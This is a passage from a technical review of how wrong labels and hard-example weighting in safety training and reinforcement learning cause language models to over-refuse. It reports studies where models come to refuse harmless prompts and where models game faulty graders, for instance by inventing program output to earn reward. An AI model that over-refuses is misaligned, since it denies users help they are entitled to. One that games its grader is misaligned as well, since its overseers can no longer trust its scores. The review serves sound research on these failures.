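Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, examine how this spillover happens within a training step. For a harmless prompt, take the log probability of a refusal minus the log probability of a helpful answer. One small step on harmful prompts changes this difference by approximately

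η × G_harmful · (G_refuse − G_answer)

Here η is the step size, and G_harmful is the average gradient from harmful prompts paired with refusals. The other two terms are the gradients the harmless prompt would produce with a refusal or an answer as its target. The dot is an inner product, which is larger when two gradients point in similar directions. If the harmful prompts' gradient resembles the refusal gradient more than the answer gradient, the step makes the model more likely to refuse the harmless prompt.

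Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Gradients from harmful prompts were also similar to one another, so they added up across the data, while gradients from harmless prompts pointed in more varied directions.

They then trained models on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless lookalikes with helpful answers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7B model answered 66% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Their own method removes the part of the lookalikes' gradients that lies in the directions shared by the harmful prompts. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. With the same examples and labels, it raised the rate to 77%, and scores on two safety tests did not fall. The 11-point improvement therefore came from changing how the model learned, not from correcting labels.

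The part of the method that separates representations also gives hard examples more weight. It uses Circle loss, which pushes harmful and harmless prompts apart and pushes hardest on the pairs whose representations are most similar. Lu and colleagues use the same loss before safety training and also report less over-refusal, so emphasizing hard cases doesn't always make a model refuse more. Each hard case here pairs a harmful prompt with a harmless one, so the extra weight teaches the model to distinguish them, whereas the Hard set contained only harmful prompts. However, both methods rely on labels to decide which prompts to push apart, and they would push a mislabeled lookalike strongly in the wrong direction.

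### Stock refusals

The wording of the target responses can also cause over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each target response in a safety dataset into a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason that follows it. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts, varying only the responses to the harmful prompts. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

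| Target response to harmful prompts | Harmless lookalikes answered (XSTest) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reason | 55% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |

Dropping the stock refusal raised the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the model answered from 39% to 71%, with a small loss of safety. On adversarial prompts, models trained only on reasons were about as safe as those trained on both the refusal and the reasons. The "Thank you for asking!" result is the most surprising, because the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Models seem to easily learn to link a fixed opening to superficial features of a prompt, such as the word "kill".

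Kim and Kim also added the stock refusal only to prompts containing one chosen word, and found that models then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. The share of harmless "shoot" questions answered fell from 88% to 72%, but stayed at 88% or above when the refusal was attached to other words. The evidence for "money" is weaker. The share answered fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the refusal was attached to any of the other four words, so only 6 points of the drop, or three of the 50 test questions for that word, were specific to "money".

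Gupta and colleagues used the models' own safe responses as targets. Chat models often refuse with stock phrases, and if many of the targets did so, they would have added to over-refusal in models trained on any of the four adversarial sets. Stock refusals could explain the gap between Hard and Random only if they were more common in the targets for hard prompts, and the study did not report how the targets were worded.

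Model capacity may matter too, since the 3B model refused more harmless prompts than the 8B model after training on each adversarial set. Training on correctly labeled prompts can explain most of the over-refusal, and the clearest evidence is that adding benign prompts removed much of it. The smaller gap between Hard-Mixed and Random-Mixed is harder to explain. Consistently misjudged prompts, stronger triggers, the order of training and the greater caution that comes with a lower attack success rate could all have contributed.

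### Hard examples in safety classifiers

Developers also train separate classifiers to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and several of these projects emphasize hard examples. A wrong label directly affects how hard an example appears, because these projects usually measure hardness by how often the classifier's output matches the recorded label.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, provide the most informative results. They first cleaned their data by having an AI model relabel every example. If its label differed from the original, they asked it three more times. If all three answers agreed on a change, experts reviewed it. The other disputed examples were labeled "borderline". After initial training, they tested the classifier three times on each training example. In a second round of training, they repeated the examples it had got wrong all three times.

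This second round raised the average F1 score across 17 tests from 0.860 to 0.864, but F1 fell from 0.936 to 0.867 on XSTest, where many prompts are harmless but resemble unsafe ones. On SorryBench, which consists of unsafe requests, F1 rose from 0.702 to 0.818. The classifier may have become more likely to call prompts unsafe, although F1 alone cannot confirm this. A third round used DPO on examples that the classifier had got right in one or two of three attempts. It brought F1 back up to 0.929 on XSTest and to 0.878 on average.

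Hardness weighting would produce a drop like the one on XSTest if wrong labels had survived the cleaning, but the drop could also have other causes. The second round trained on written reasoning, and its examples may have been one-sided, like the Hard set. The recovery in the third round is easier to interpret. Examples with mixed results were more useful than examples with consistent failures, which fits the earlier evidence from preference pairs with margins near zero.

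Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, tried to separate difficulty from annotation noise. Their classifier judged each example four times and got 85% of the examples right every time. In training, they repeated only the examples it got right two or three times. GuardReasoner, by contrast, trains its classifier on any example that received both right and wrong verdicts, and gives more weight to examples with more wrong verdicts.

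These rules differ greatly in how well they screen out wrong labels. Suppose the teacher's harmless question is mislabeled "unsafe", and a classifier correctly judges it harmless 95% of the time. Suppose another question is so borderline that the classifier is equally likely to call it harmless or unsafe. The table gives the chance that each rule would select each question, assuming that GuardReasoner also uses four verdicts.

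| Method | Examples selected | Clear case, wrong label | Evenly divided case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT-Guard, second round | Right 0 times in 3 | 86% | 13% |
| GuardReasoner | Right 1 to 3 times in 4 | 19% | 88% |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Right 2 or 3 times in 4 | 1% | 63% |

Selecting examples on which most of the classifier's verdicts are right removes nearly all clear mistakes of this kind. But it often selects contested examples, and it doesn't remove systematic errors that the classifier has already learned, because verdicts that repeat those errors count as right.

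Repeating the examples selected by the most cautious rule improved average F1 by about half a percentage point, little more than the typical variation between repeated tests of the same classifier. When Sreedhar and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on the difficult examples, average F1 fell by 1.1%.

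## Does an unreliable grader cause the same problem in reinforcement learning?

An unreliable grader causes partly the same problem in reinforcement learning, where the grader scores new responses as the model produces them and a wrong score has the role of a wrong label. The most common methods give rare scores extra weight, so a mistaken pass on a hard prompt is unusually influential. In mathematics and code, however, random grading errors have mostly slowed learning, and the worst failures came from errors that the model could learn to trigger. A grader that checks only for harm has a similar weakness, because a refusal nearly always passes.

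### How a rare pass gets a large weight

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) repeats four steps:

1. The model samples several responses to a prompt, often eight.
2. An automatic grader scores each response, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. Each response gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

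With pass-or-fail scores, a response's advantage depends only on whether it passed and how many responses in its group passed. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantage as √(failed/passed) for a passed response and −√(passed/failed) for a failed one. The table applies these formulas to groups of eight responses.

| Responses passed | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Each pass, without the division |
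|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.13 |

Suppose the model fails a prompt eight times and the grader wrongly passes one response, giving it an advantage of about 2.6. If four of the other responses had correctly passed, the same mistake would get about 0.8. The error has 3.4 times as much influence on the prompt the model cannot do. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the ratio would be 2.3, so the division strengthens an emphasis that already comes from subtracting the average score.

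When all eight responses fail, there is also no correct pass alongside a mistaken one. If the grader marks them all correctly, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. A single false pass gives the group a full-strength effect based entirely on an error. For a prompt the model always fails, a grader that wrongly passes 1% of failures would do this in about 8% of groups. As with wrong labels, random false passes largely cancel out, but those that repeatedly favor the same kind of response add up.

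*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division gives extra weight to both the easiest and the hardest prompts. By its formula, a small improvement counts 2.3 times as much at a success rate of 5% or 95% as at 50%. This differs from ordinary hardness weighting because a rare failure on an easy prompt counts as much as a rare pass on a hard one.

A large weight is appropriate when the rare pass is correct. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that comparing responses within a group understates the value of correct responses to hard prompts. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, a correct response scores 0.95 above the model's true average, but only 0.875 above the average of a group of eight responses with one pass.

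Wang and colleagues tested whether the weighting does harm when a response can pass through a lucky guess. They trained a 500-million-parameter model on mathematics, giving every passed response the same advantage. On four tests with a small set of possible answers, it averaged 43.1%, compared with 38.5% for GRPO. On four tests with open answers, the two methods scored about the same. This fits the idea that GRPO had been rewarding lucky guesses. But on the first four tests, Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, scored only 38.6%, while DAPO, a variant that keeps it, scored 42.8%. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found that omitting the division changed little in short training runs with a 1-billion-parameter model. There is therefore only weak evidence that the division itself does much harm.

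### Experiments that corrupt the grader

Most experiments with deliberate grading errors use mathematics or code, where researchers can check what the model has learned. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and flipped the results of the tests used to grade them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on code, with grading set to produce chosen rates of false passes and false failures. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, taught models decimal arithmetic with a grader that passed any response containing a particular word.

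The next table gives scores out of 100, measured without the added errors. The first two rows come from Plesner and colleagues, and the others from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

| Errors added to the grader | Task | Score with errors | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results flipped in 10% of groups | Code, Qwen3 8B | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| All results flipped for 10% of single responses | Code, Qwen3 8B | 86.4 | 90.0 |
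| Scores flipped on 40% of questions | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Random errors, mostly false failures | Code, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Random errors, mostly false passes | Code, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Every response with "Certainly" passes | Arithmetic | 64.3 | 85.6 |
| Every response with "python" passes | Arithmetic | 0.6 | 85.6 |

Training tolerated considerable random error. When Plesner and colleagues flipped whole groups, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean result at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. They did only a few runs at each rate, so the true losses could be larger.

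Flipping single responses did more harm than flipping whole groups at the same rate, possibly because rare passes get extra weight. If every response fails and the grader flips all the results, they all pass and the model still learns nothing from the group. If the grader flips the results for only one response, that response gets an advantage of 2.6. Plesner and colleagues also attribute the difference to how errors combine within a group before the division, but the single-response results come from only two runs.

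Tolerance for grading errors also depends on the model and the training method. The experiment with 40% of questions flipped used PPO, an older method that does not compare responses within a group. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped. They also report that in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

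Systematic false passes were far more dangerous. Under the "Certainly" rule, models learned to open with that word but still did mostly correct arithmetic. Under the "python" rule, they learned to write something resembling a program and make up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the grader made very few errors at the start, because the model learned to produce the responses that the grader wrongly passed. Systematic false failures were usually less harmful, since a model can learn to avoid what triggers them. For example, when the grader failed correct answers written in English, the model switched to Chinese.

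In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute some of the more optimistic findings. They checked a dataset that earlier researchers had treated as entirely mislabeled and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by about 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Human errors also did harm. In a sample of 600 questions about databases, 62% had faulty answers, and training on the originals gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on corrected versions.

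These wrong answers may have been especially harmful because the model could easily produce them. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that training can reinforce a wrong answer only if the model sometimes gives it. If the answer key lists 417 when the right answer is 80, almost every response fails and the model learns nothing from that group of responses. If the key contains a mistake that the model often makes, some responses pass and the mistake becomes more common. This may be why *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) got good results after randomly altering 60% of the answers, but not after altering 90%.

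### Choosing prompts by difficulty

Developers often choose training prompts by how often the model passes them. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes the usual practice as keeping those with intermediate pass rates, because a group teaches nothing if every response gets the same score. With a pass rate of p, the chance that eight responses include both a pass and a failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

*ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates that this is 99% when p is 50% and 34% when p is 5%. However, *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) compares ways of choosing a tenth of the available prompts and favors the hardest over those of medium difficulty.

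Grading errors are another reason to be cautious about hard prompts. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 2% of incorrect responses and never fails a correct one. About 2% of the passes are false if the model succeeds half the time, but about half are false if it succeeds only 2% of the time. Graders can also be less accurate on hard prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

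The hardest prompts are also difficult to identify reliably. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the same candidate prompts in five runs, and each run labeled between 145 and 150 of them hard. One way of combining the runs gave 74 hard prompts and another gave 228.

Zhu and Kang came closest to testing prompt selection together with grading errors. With half of the reference answers wrong, they tried dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses all get the same score and so favors prompts of medium difficulty. It did about as well as plain GRPO on the same data, but more than 3 points worse than plain GRPO with correct answers. Omitting the division by the standard deviation did not make up the loss either. They did not compare hard prompts with random ones, so it remains unknown whether choosing the hardest prompts would have made the errors more damaging.

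### What changes when the grader judges harm

Safety training has no set of correct answers to grade against, and reasonable people disagree about many of the verdicts, so the grader is usually another language model. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), for example, a language model compares every pair among four responses and picks the safer and more appropriate response in each pair. If such a judge is consistently too strict, the scores it gives can keep rising while the trained model gets worse, and there are no correct answers to reveal the problem.

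A model can also earn reward from a mistaken safety grader more easily than from a mistaken mathematics grader. It would rarely produce the arbitrary wrong number that a mathematics grader marks as correct, but it can always refuse a request.

Even random errors can favor refusal. Suppose a model answers the teacher's question about household chemicals seven times and refuses once. The grader wrongly flags 5% of helpful answers as harmful but never flags a refusal. In about 30% of such groups, it flags at least one answer. If it flags exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.6, while the refusal gets +0.4. Every such error makes refusing look better, whichever answer is flagged. If the grader consistently flagged all seven answers, the refusal would be the only response to pass and would get an advantage of 2.6. Once the model always refused, all eight responses would pass, and nothing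 in the group would push it back towards answering.

Even a grader that judges harm perfectly can reward refusal, because refusing a harmless request is not harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training Qwen3-4B, with a group-based method similar to GRPO, on harmful prompts that drew both safe and unsafe responses across eight samples. When the reward covered only safety, the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Even if the model refused every harmful prompt, it must also have refused at least 64% of the harmless ones.

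A second version used the same prompts but also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals. Refusals fell to 5.3%. WildGuard rated 98.1% of the responses safe, up from 64.7% before training, although a stricter judge rated 86.5% safe after training. Since the prompts were the same, the difference in refusals came from the reward. Fixing wrong verdicts would not have removed the incentive to refuse.

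*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. When trained only on harmful prompts with a safety reward, the model defaulted to short refusals, even for harmless requests. Adding harmless and ambiguous prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, reduced the refusals. This matches the earlier finding that mixing in adversarially framed benign prompts reduced over-refusal in supervised training.

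Other evidence suggests that emphasizing extreme scores can add to over-refusal, depending on the rest of the training. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that plain GRPO raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 25.6% in one 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.4% to only 2.0% in another. Keeping only the three-quarters of responses with the most contrasting advantages, used alone on the second model, gave 10.2% over-refusal, though this figure comes from a separate comparison and other settings may have differed. When training included a separate reward for harmless prompts and a limit on how far the model could drift on them, over-refusal was 1.4% without this selection and 1.2% with it.

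Graders that give partial credit can cause the opposite error. If all eight responses to a harmful prompt are harmful, the least harmful one may still get a positive advantage, and training then makes it more likely. *CoRPO* (2025) describes this problem for failed responses in general. The preference pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF have a similar problem, because the preferred response was often just the less harmful of two harmful ones.

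None of these safety experiments deliberately corrupted the grader, and no published experiment appears to have done so for refusals of harmful requests. The closest is *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), which rewards a model for declining to judge a claim when the evidence is insufficient. It attributes the risk of collapse to labels paired with the wrong examples. Its task concerns missing evidence rather than harm, so it cannot show how many wrong verdicts safety training can withstand.

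## How can training use difficulty without trusting wrong labels?

A high loss shows that a model and a label disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Training can still use hard examples if there is another way to tell, such as having a person recheck the label, using a second model trained on better data, assuming an error rate, or looking at how annotators voted. Each of these methods misses some errors.

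### Rechecking the hardest labels

The simplest option is to have people recheck the labels on the hardest examples. In the invented set of 10,000 prompts, the 1,000 with the highest loss include all 600 wrong labels, so rechecking those would find every error with a tenth of the work of rechecking the whole set. Rechecking a random 1,000 would find about 60. The other 400 high-loss prompts stay in training, and a developer can safely give them extra weight because someone has confirmed their labels.

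Real errors are harder to find, because people's mistakes often have losses similar to those of correct labels. When Chong and colleagues ranked examples by loss, checking twice as many examples as there were errors caught 65% to 88% of the errors, depending on the dataset. At those rates, 1,200 checks on the invented set would find between 390 and 530 of the 600 errors.

Errors that a whole crowd shares are the most likely to remain after correction. Chong and colleagues corrected the highest-ranked labels in their validation and test sets, then measured accuracy on the tweets again. The new figure was within 0.1 points of accuracy on the experts' labels when the errors came from dissenting annotators, but still 6.5 points too high when they came from the majority vote of online workers, because the models had learned many of the crowd's mistakes.

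Rechecking also finds examples whose correct label reviewers can't agree on. Chong and colleagues asked five workers to review each of 1,310 film reviews that an earlier method had flagged. On 541 of them, fewer than three workers supported the original label. Of those, 183 had a majority for one replacement, and the other 358 had no majority for any label. A safety team that forces a verdict on every rechecked prompt would make many contested examples look certain.

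### Language models as reviewers

A language model that has never trained on a dataset may detect label errors that a model fine-tuned on it has learned to reproduce. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four language models to judge whether the text in each of 640 examples agreed with its source. They ran each model with four prompts and averaged the predictions. Two of the researchers then reviewed every example where the models' prediction differed from the recorded label.

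Reviewers judged between 6% and 21% of the labels in each of the four datasets to be wrong. A model's disagreement with a label was a weak signal by itself, since only 28% to 62% of the disputed labels were errors. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were errors. Nobody reviewed the examples on which the models agreed with the label, so the study can't show how many wrong labels the models accepted.

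Nahum and colleagues also used the models to correct training labels without human review. Reversing the labels that the models contradicted with high confidence improved a fine-tuned classifier by up to 4%, and worked better than deleting those examples. Reversing random labels did not help. They estimate that annotation by language models costs between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as human annotation, so a developer could screen every label this way and have people review only the disputed ones.

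Whether a text agrees with its source usually has a right answer, but safety labels are often more subjective, and the evidence for them is weaker. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to find unreasonable labels for emotions, moral themes and slurs that some LGBTQ people have reclaimed. They count a label as reasonable if someone who would choose a different one can still accept the reasoning behind it. The worked examples in the prompt include the text to be labeled and its recorded label, so the model only has to copy that label. If it doesn't, the method marks the label as suspect.

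GPT-4 and GPT-4o's rejections of emotion labels matched people's judgments of which labels were unreasonable far better than chance, but those of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B did not. People also preferred the GPT-4 models' replacement labels to the originals. The judges were six student researchers, all men in their twenties. Replacing the suspect labels throughout two emotion datasets, including the test labels, raised a small classifier's F1 score by only 0.001 and 0.003. When Chochlakis and colleagues replaced only the training labels, the scores fell by about 0.01.

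The method also did worse on harm labels that assumed the speaker belonged to the group a slur refers to. A model used to review safety labels could likewise mark a minority's reasonable judgment as a mistake. Using the model to select labels for people to discuss is safer than letting it overwrite the labels.

### Telling hard examples from mislabeled ones

Some methods try to distinguish hard examples from mislabeled ones using information that the loss does not reveal. *Learning with Noisy Labels Using Hyperspherical Margin Weighting* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the network's scores for the classes other than the recorded one. An unusual ship may look a little like both a car and an airplane, so those two classes get similar scores. If the picture is of an airplane mislabeled "ship", the score for "airplane" stands out from the scores for the remaining classes. The method combines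 this gap with the difference between the recorded class's score and the highest score among the other classes. It relies most on measurements from early in training, when the signals are clearest.

Weighting examples this way raised plain training's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.7% to 93.2% when 20% of labels had scattered errors, and from 57.9% to 89.8% when 50% did. At these error rates, the weighting barely improved the strongest existing method tested.

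The idea doesn't transfer directly to "refuse" and "answer", because two labels leave only one class besides the recorded one and no second alternative to compare it with. Labels that name a category of harm would provide more classes, but nobody appears to have tested the method on them.

### Dropping or discounting high losses

A developer who cannot recheck labels can reduce the influence of the hardest examples. Dropping the hardest tenth of the invented set removes all 600 errors, but also 400 of the 1,000 hard prompts with correct labels. In real data, those correctly labeled prompts could include rare attacks that the model still answers, which are the most useful examples for training it. Selective DPO makes a similar trade-off when it drops the hardest half of the preference pairs.

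A cutoff based on probability can be less wasteful. If training ignored every label with p below 0.10, it would drop the 600 errors (p = 0.05) and keep all 1,000 hard prompts (p = 0.30). Real examples don't separate this neatly, so a cutoff would still remove some rare cases with correct labels.

Generalized cross-entropy discounts hard examples gradually instead. Its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

The usual setting is q = 0.7, which gives an example a pull of p^0.7 × (1 − p). In the invented set, this reduces the mislabeled prompts' share of the total pull from 34% under ordinary cross-entropy to 9%. The share from hard, correctly labeled prompts barely changes, from 41% to 39%.

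How much to discount hard examples depends on how many labels are wrong, which developers rarely know. Pellegrino and colleagues found that the best cutoff for their Piecewise-zero Loss ranged from 0.005 to 0.10 across datasets and error rates. When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, generalized cross-entropy at its usual setting was much better than cross-entropy at exposing label errors, with an F1 score of 0.909 against 0.769. It was worse on clothing images with 10% wrong labels, scoring 0.737 against 0.824. Safety datasets with error rates of a few percent are closer to the clothing dataset, where a strong discount can do more harm than good.

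### Comparing the model with one trained on held-out data

RHO-LOSS emphasizes hard examples only if another model shows that they are learnable. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, train a small model on held-out data and record its loss on every training example. Then, at each step, they take a large random batch, score each example, and train on the tenth with the highest scores:

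score = loss under the current model − loss under the held-out model

With cross-entropy, this score equals log(h/p), where p is the current model's probability for the recorded label and h is the held-out model's. An example scores highly if the current model assigns its label a low probability and the held-out model assigns it a high one. The probabilities in the next table are invented.

| Prompt and recorded label | p | h | Score |
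|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, correct "answer" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Teacher's question, wrong "refuse" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Picric acid, correct "answer", similar questions held out | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| Picric acid, correct "answer", nothing similar held out | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "Dangerous gas", wrong "refuse", same mistake in held-out labels | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.9 |

The method ignores the isolated mistake on the teacher's question and selects the picric acid question, while highest-loss selection could not tell the two apart. The last two rows show that it can fail by skipping a rare case that the held-out data doesn't cover, or by selecting a systematic error that the held-out labels share. Mindermann and colleagues want to skip outliers because they matter little to average accuracy, but a rare attack can matter a great deal to safety. They also warn that the method could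 neglect minority groups, and suggest choosing unbiased held-out data to prevent this.

Their experiments drew the held-out data from the same source as the training data. That is enough for random errors, because learning the errors in one set does not help a model predict the labels in the other. To protect against a mistake that both sets share, a safety team would need held-out labels from careful reviewers who had not followed the rule that caused it.

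The researchers also trained a neural network on its highest-loss examples, with and without label noise added by randomly changing 10% of the labels. The table gives final test accuracy. CINIC-10 is a larger set of small photographs, and Clothing-1M contains about a million clothing images with labels collected from the web, many of which are wrong.

| Dataset | Added errors | Highest-loss selection | Random selection | RHO-LOSS |
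|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| CINIC-10 | None | 36% | 80% | 83% |
| CINIC-10 | 10% | 16% | 78% | 82% |
| Clothing-1M | None | 65% | 70% | 72% |

On CIFAR-10, selecting the examples with the highest loss beat random selection by 3 points with the original labels, but trailed it by 57 points after the researchers corrupted a tenth of those labels. Dietterich found the same reversal with boosting, though it was much smaller. On CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, high-loss selection did badly even without added errors, so wrong labels are not its only problem. Mindermann and colleagues report that it also lost much of its accuracy when errors followed typical confusions between classes and when they added ambiguous images.

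These runs used images and kept only a tenth of each batch, which is an extreme form of hardness weighting. On two language tasks without added noise, RHO-LOSS beat random selection by 2 and 4 points. Nobody appears to have tried RHO-LOSS on refusals.

The method adds three steps that need extra computing. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which evaluates ways to train language models efficiently, lists them as training the held-out model, running it once over the training data, and scoring each large batch. A developer can reuse the results of the first two across many training runs. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that scoring ten examples for every one used takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step. But the held-out model can be small. On CIFAR images, one with 1/21 as many parameters as the main network worked as well as a full-sized one.

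### Correcting DPO for an assumed error rate

Two variants of DPO accept that some pairs have wrong labels without trying to identify them. A developer supplies an estimated error rate, e, which must be below one half. As before, p is the model's implied probability that the preferred response beats the rejected one. Conservative DPO uses the loss

−(1 − e) log p − e log(1 − p)

and robust DPO, the method in *Provably Robust DPO*, uses

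[−(1 − e) log p + e log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2e)

Conservative DPO treats each preference label as having a probability e of being wrong. Its loss is lowest when the model assigns the labeled preference a probability of 1 − e, so with e = 0.1, training pushes the model toward 0.9 rather than toward certainty about a pair that may be mislabeled. Robust DPO subtracts the average effect of random flips from the loss. If exactly a share e of the labels are flipped at random, its expected loss on the noisy labels equals the ordinary DPO loss on the clean ones.

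Plain DPO gives each pair a gradient weight of 1 − p. Of the two corrections, conservative DPO subtracts e from this weight and robust DPO adds e/(1 − 2e). The table shows the weights for e = 0.1.

| Pair | p | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model strongly disagrees with the label | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Model is undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
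| Model strongly agrees with the label | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 |

If the invented set consisted of preference pairs and e were 0.06, robust DPO would cut the errors' share of the total weight from 34% to 26%. It relies on the easy, correct pairs to do this, so it works poorly with hard-example mining.

A single error rate is a poor model of systematic errors. Suppose annotators wrongly prefer a refusal in 90 of 100 similar "dangerous gas" pairs, while the error rate for the whole dataset is 6%. If the model treats the 100 pairs alike, plain DPO learns to favor refusal with a probability of 0.90. With e = 0.06, conservative DPO lowers this to 0.85 and robust DPO raises it to 0.95. Robust DPO assumes that 6% of these labels are wrong, so it treats most of the 10 correct ones as noise. Adjusting for the errors in this group would require knowing that its error rate is 90%, and anyone who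 knew that could correct the labels directly.

Contested pairs cause a similar problem. If annotators really divided 74–26, Robust DPO with e = 0.1 turns that split into 80–20, which makes the model overconfident in the majority's view.

### Cleaning first, then training from easy to hard

Another approach removes doubtful labels before training and then introduces the hard examples gradually. Kumar and colleagues tested this on safety data. They took the preference pairs that had survived their screening and ranked them by hardness. Their method, Staged-Competence, then works as follows:

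1. Divide the ranked pairs into three equal groups, from easiest to hardest.
2. Train on the easiest group with DPO, starting with its easiest pairs and adding harder ones at a slowing rate. A quarter of the way through the stage, half of the group is in use.
3. Make the resulting model the new reference model, which resets every margin to zero.
4. Repeat with the middle group and then with the hardest.

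The experiments used three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in refusals had been removed, with three training runs of each method. The table gives the average share of harmful responses on three sets of harmful prompts that differed from the training data.

| Method | Order of the pairs | New reference models | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | No | 23.5% |
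| Sequential | Fixed, easy to hard | No | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, random within each | Yes | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | One pool that grows from easy to hard | No | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, with a growing pool in each | Yes | 9.9% |

Staged-Competence also cut the average success rate of five kinds of attack from 37.4% to 20.9%. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest was 0.0% to 1.1%, depending on the model, compared with 0.0% to 1.6% for standard DPO. The safety gain therefore did not come from refusing everything that looked dangerous, although XSTest's plainly worded questions don't test how the models treat harmless prompts framed as attacks. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 1 to 3 points.

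These results show that hard safety pairs can be useful after cleaning. They do not show how the method handles wrong labels, because every method compared used the same cleaned data. Kumar and colleagues also ran an experiment with 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, which they think remained noisier. Harmful responses fell from 58.5% with standard DPO to 23.2% with Staged-Competence for one model, but only from 72.2% to 65.6% for another. Each figure comes from a single run, the two datasets differ in many ways besides noise, and Kumar and colleagues did not report over-refusal for this experiment.

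Any remaining errors would probably cause trouble, because the last stage trains only on the hardest third of the pairs. An overall error rate of 5% could become as much as 15% there, and no later training would undo the damage. Sqrt-Competence may be safer for doubtful data, since its pool still includes the easy pairs at the end. It achieved about 70% of the improvement.

Correcting labels can help modestly on its own. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes splitting a safety classifier's training data in two and using models trained on each half to correct the labels in the other. This raised average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Models trained on either half would learn any mistake that ran through the whole dataset, so the procedure should work best on scattered errors.

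### Keeping contested examples apart

Contested prompts need different treatment, since rechecking them cannot produce a correct label. One option is to train on the annotators' votes as a soft label. If 70% would refuse and 30% would answer, the loss for a predicted refusal probability of q is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The gradient on each prompt is the difference between the model's prediction q and 0.7, so it is zero once the model predicts the 70/30 split. The contested labels that supplied 69% of the summed gradient magnitude in an earlier example would then supply none, and training would not push the model to memorize which wording got which label.

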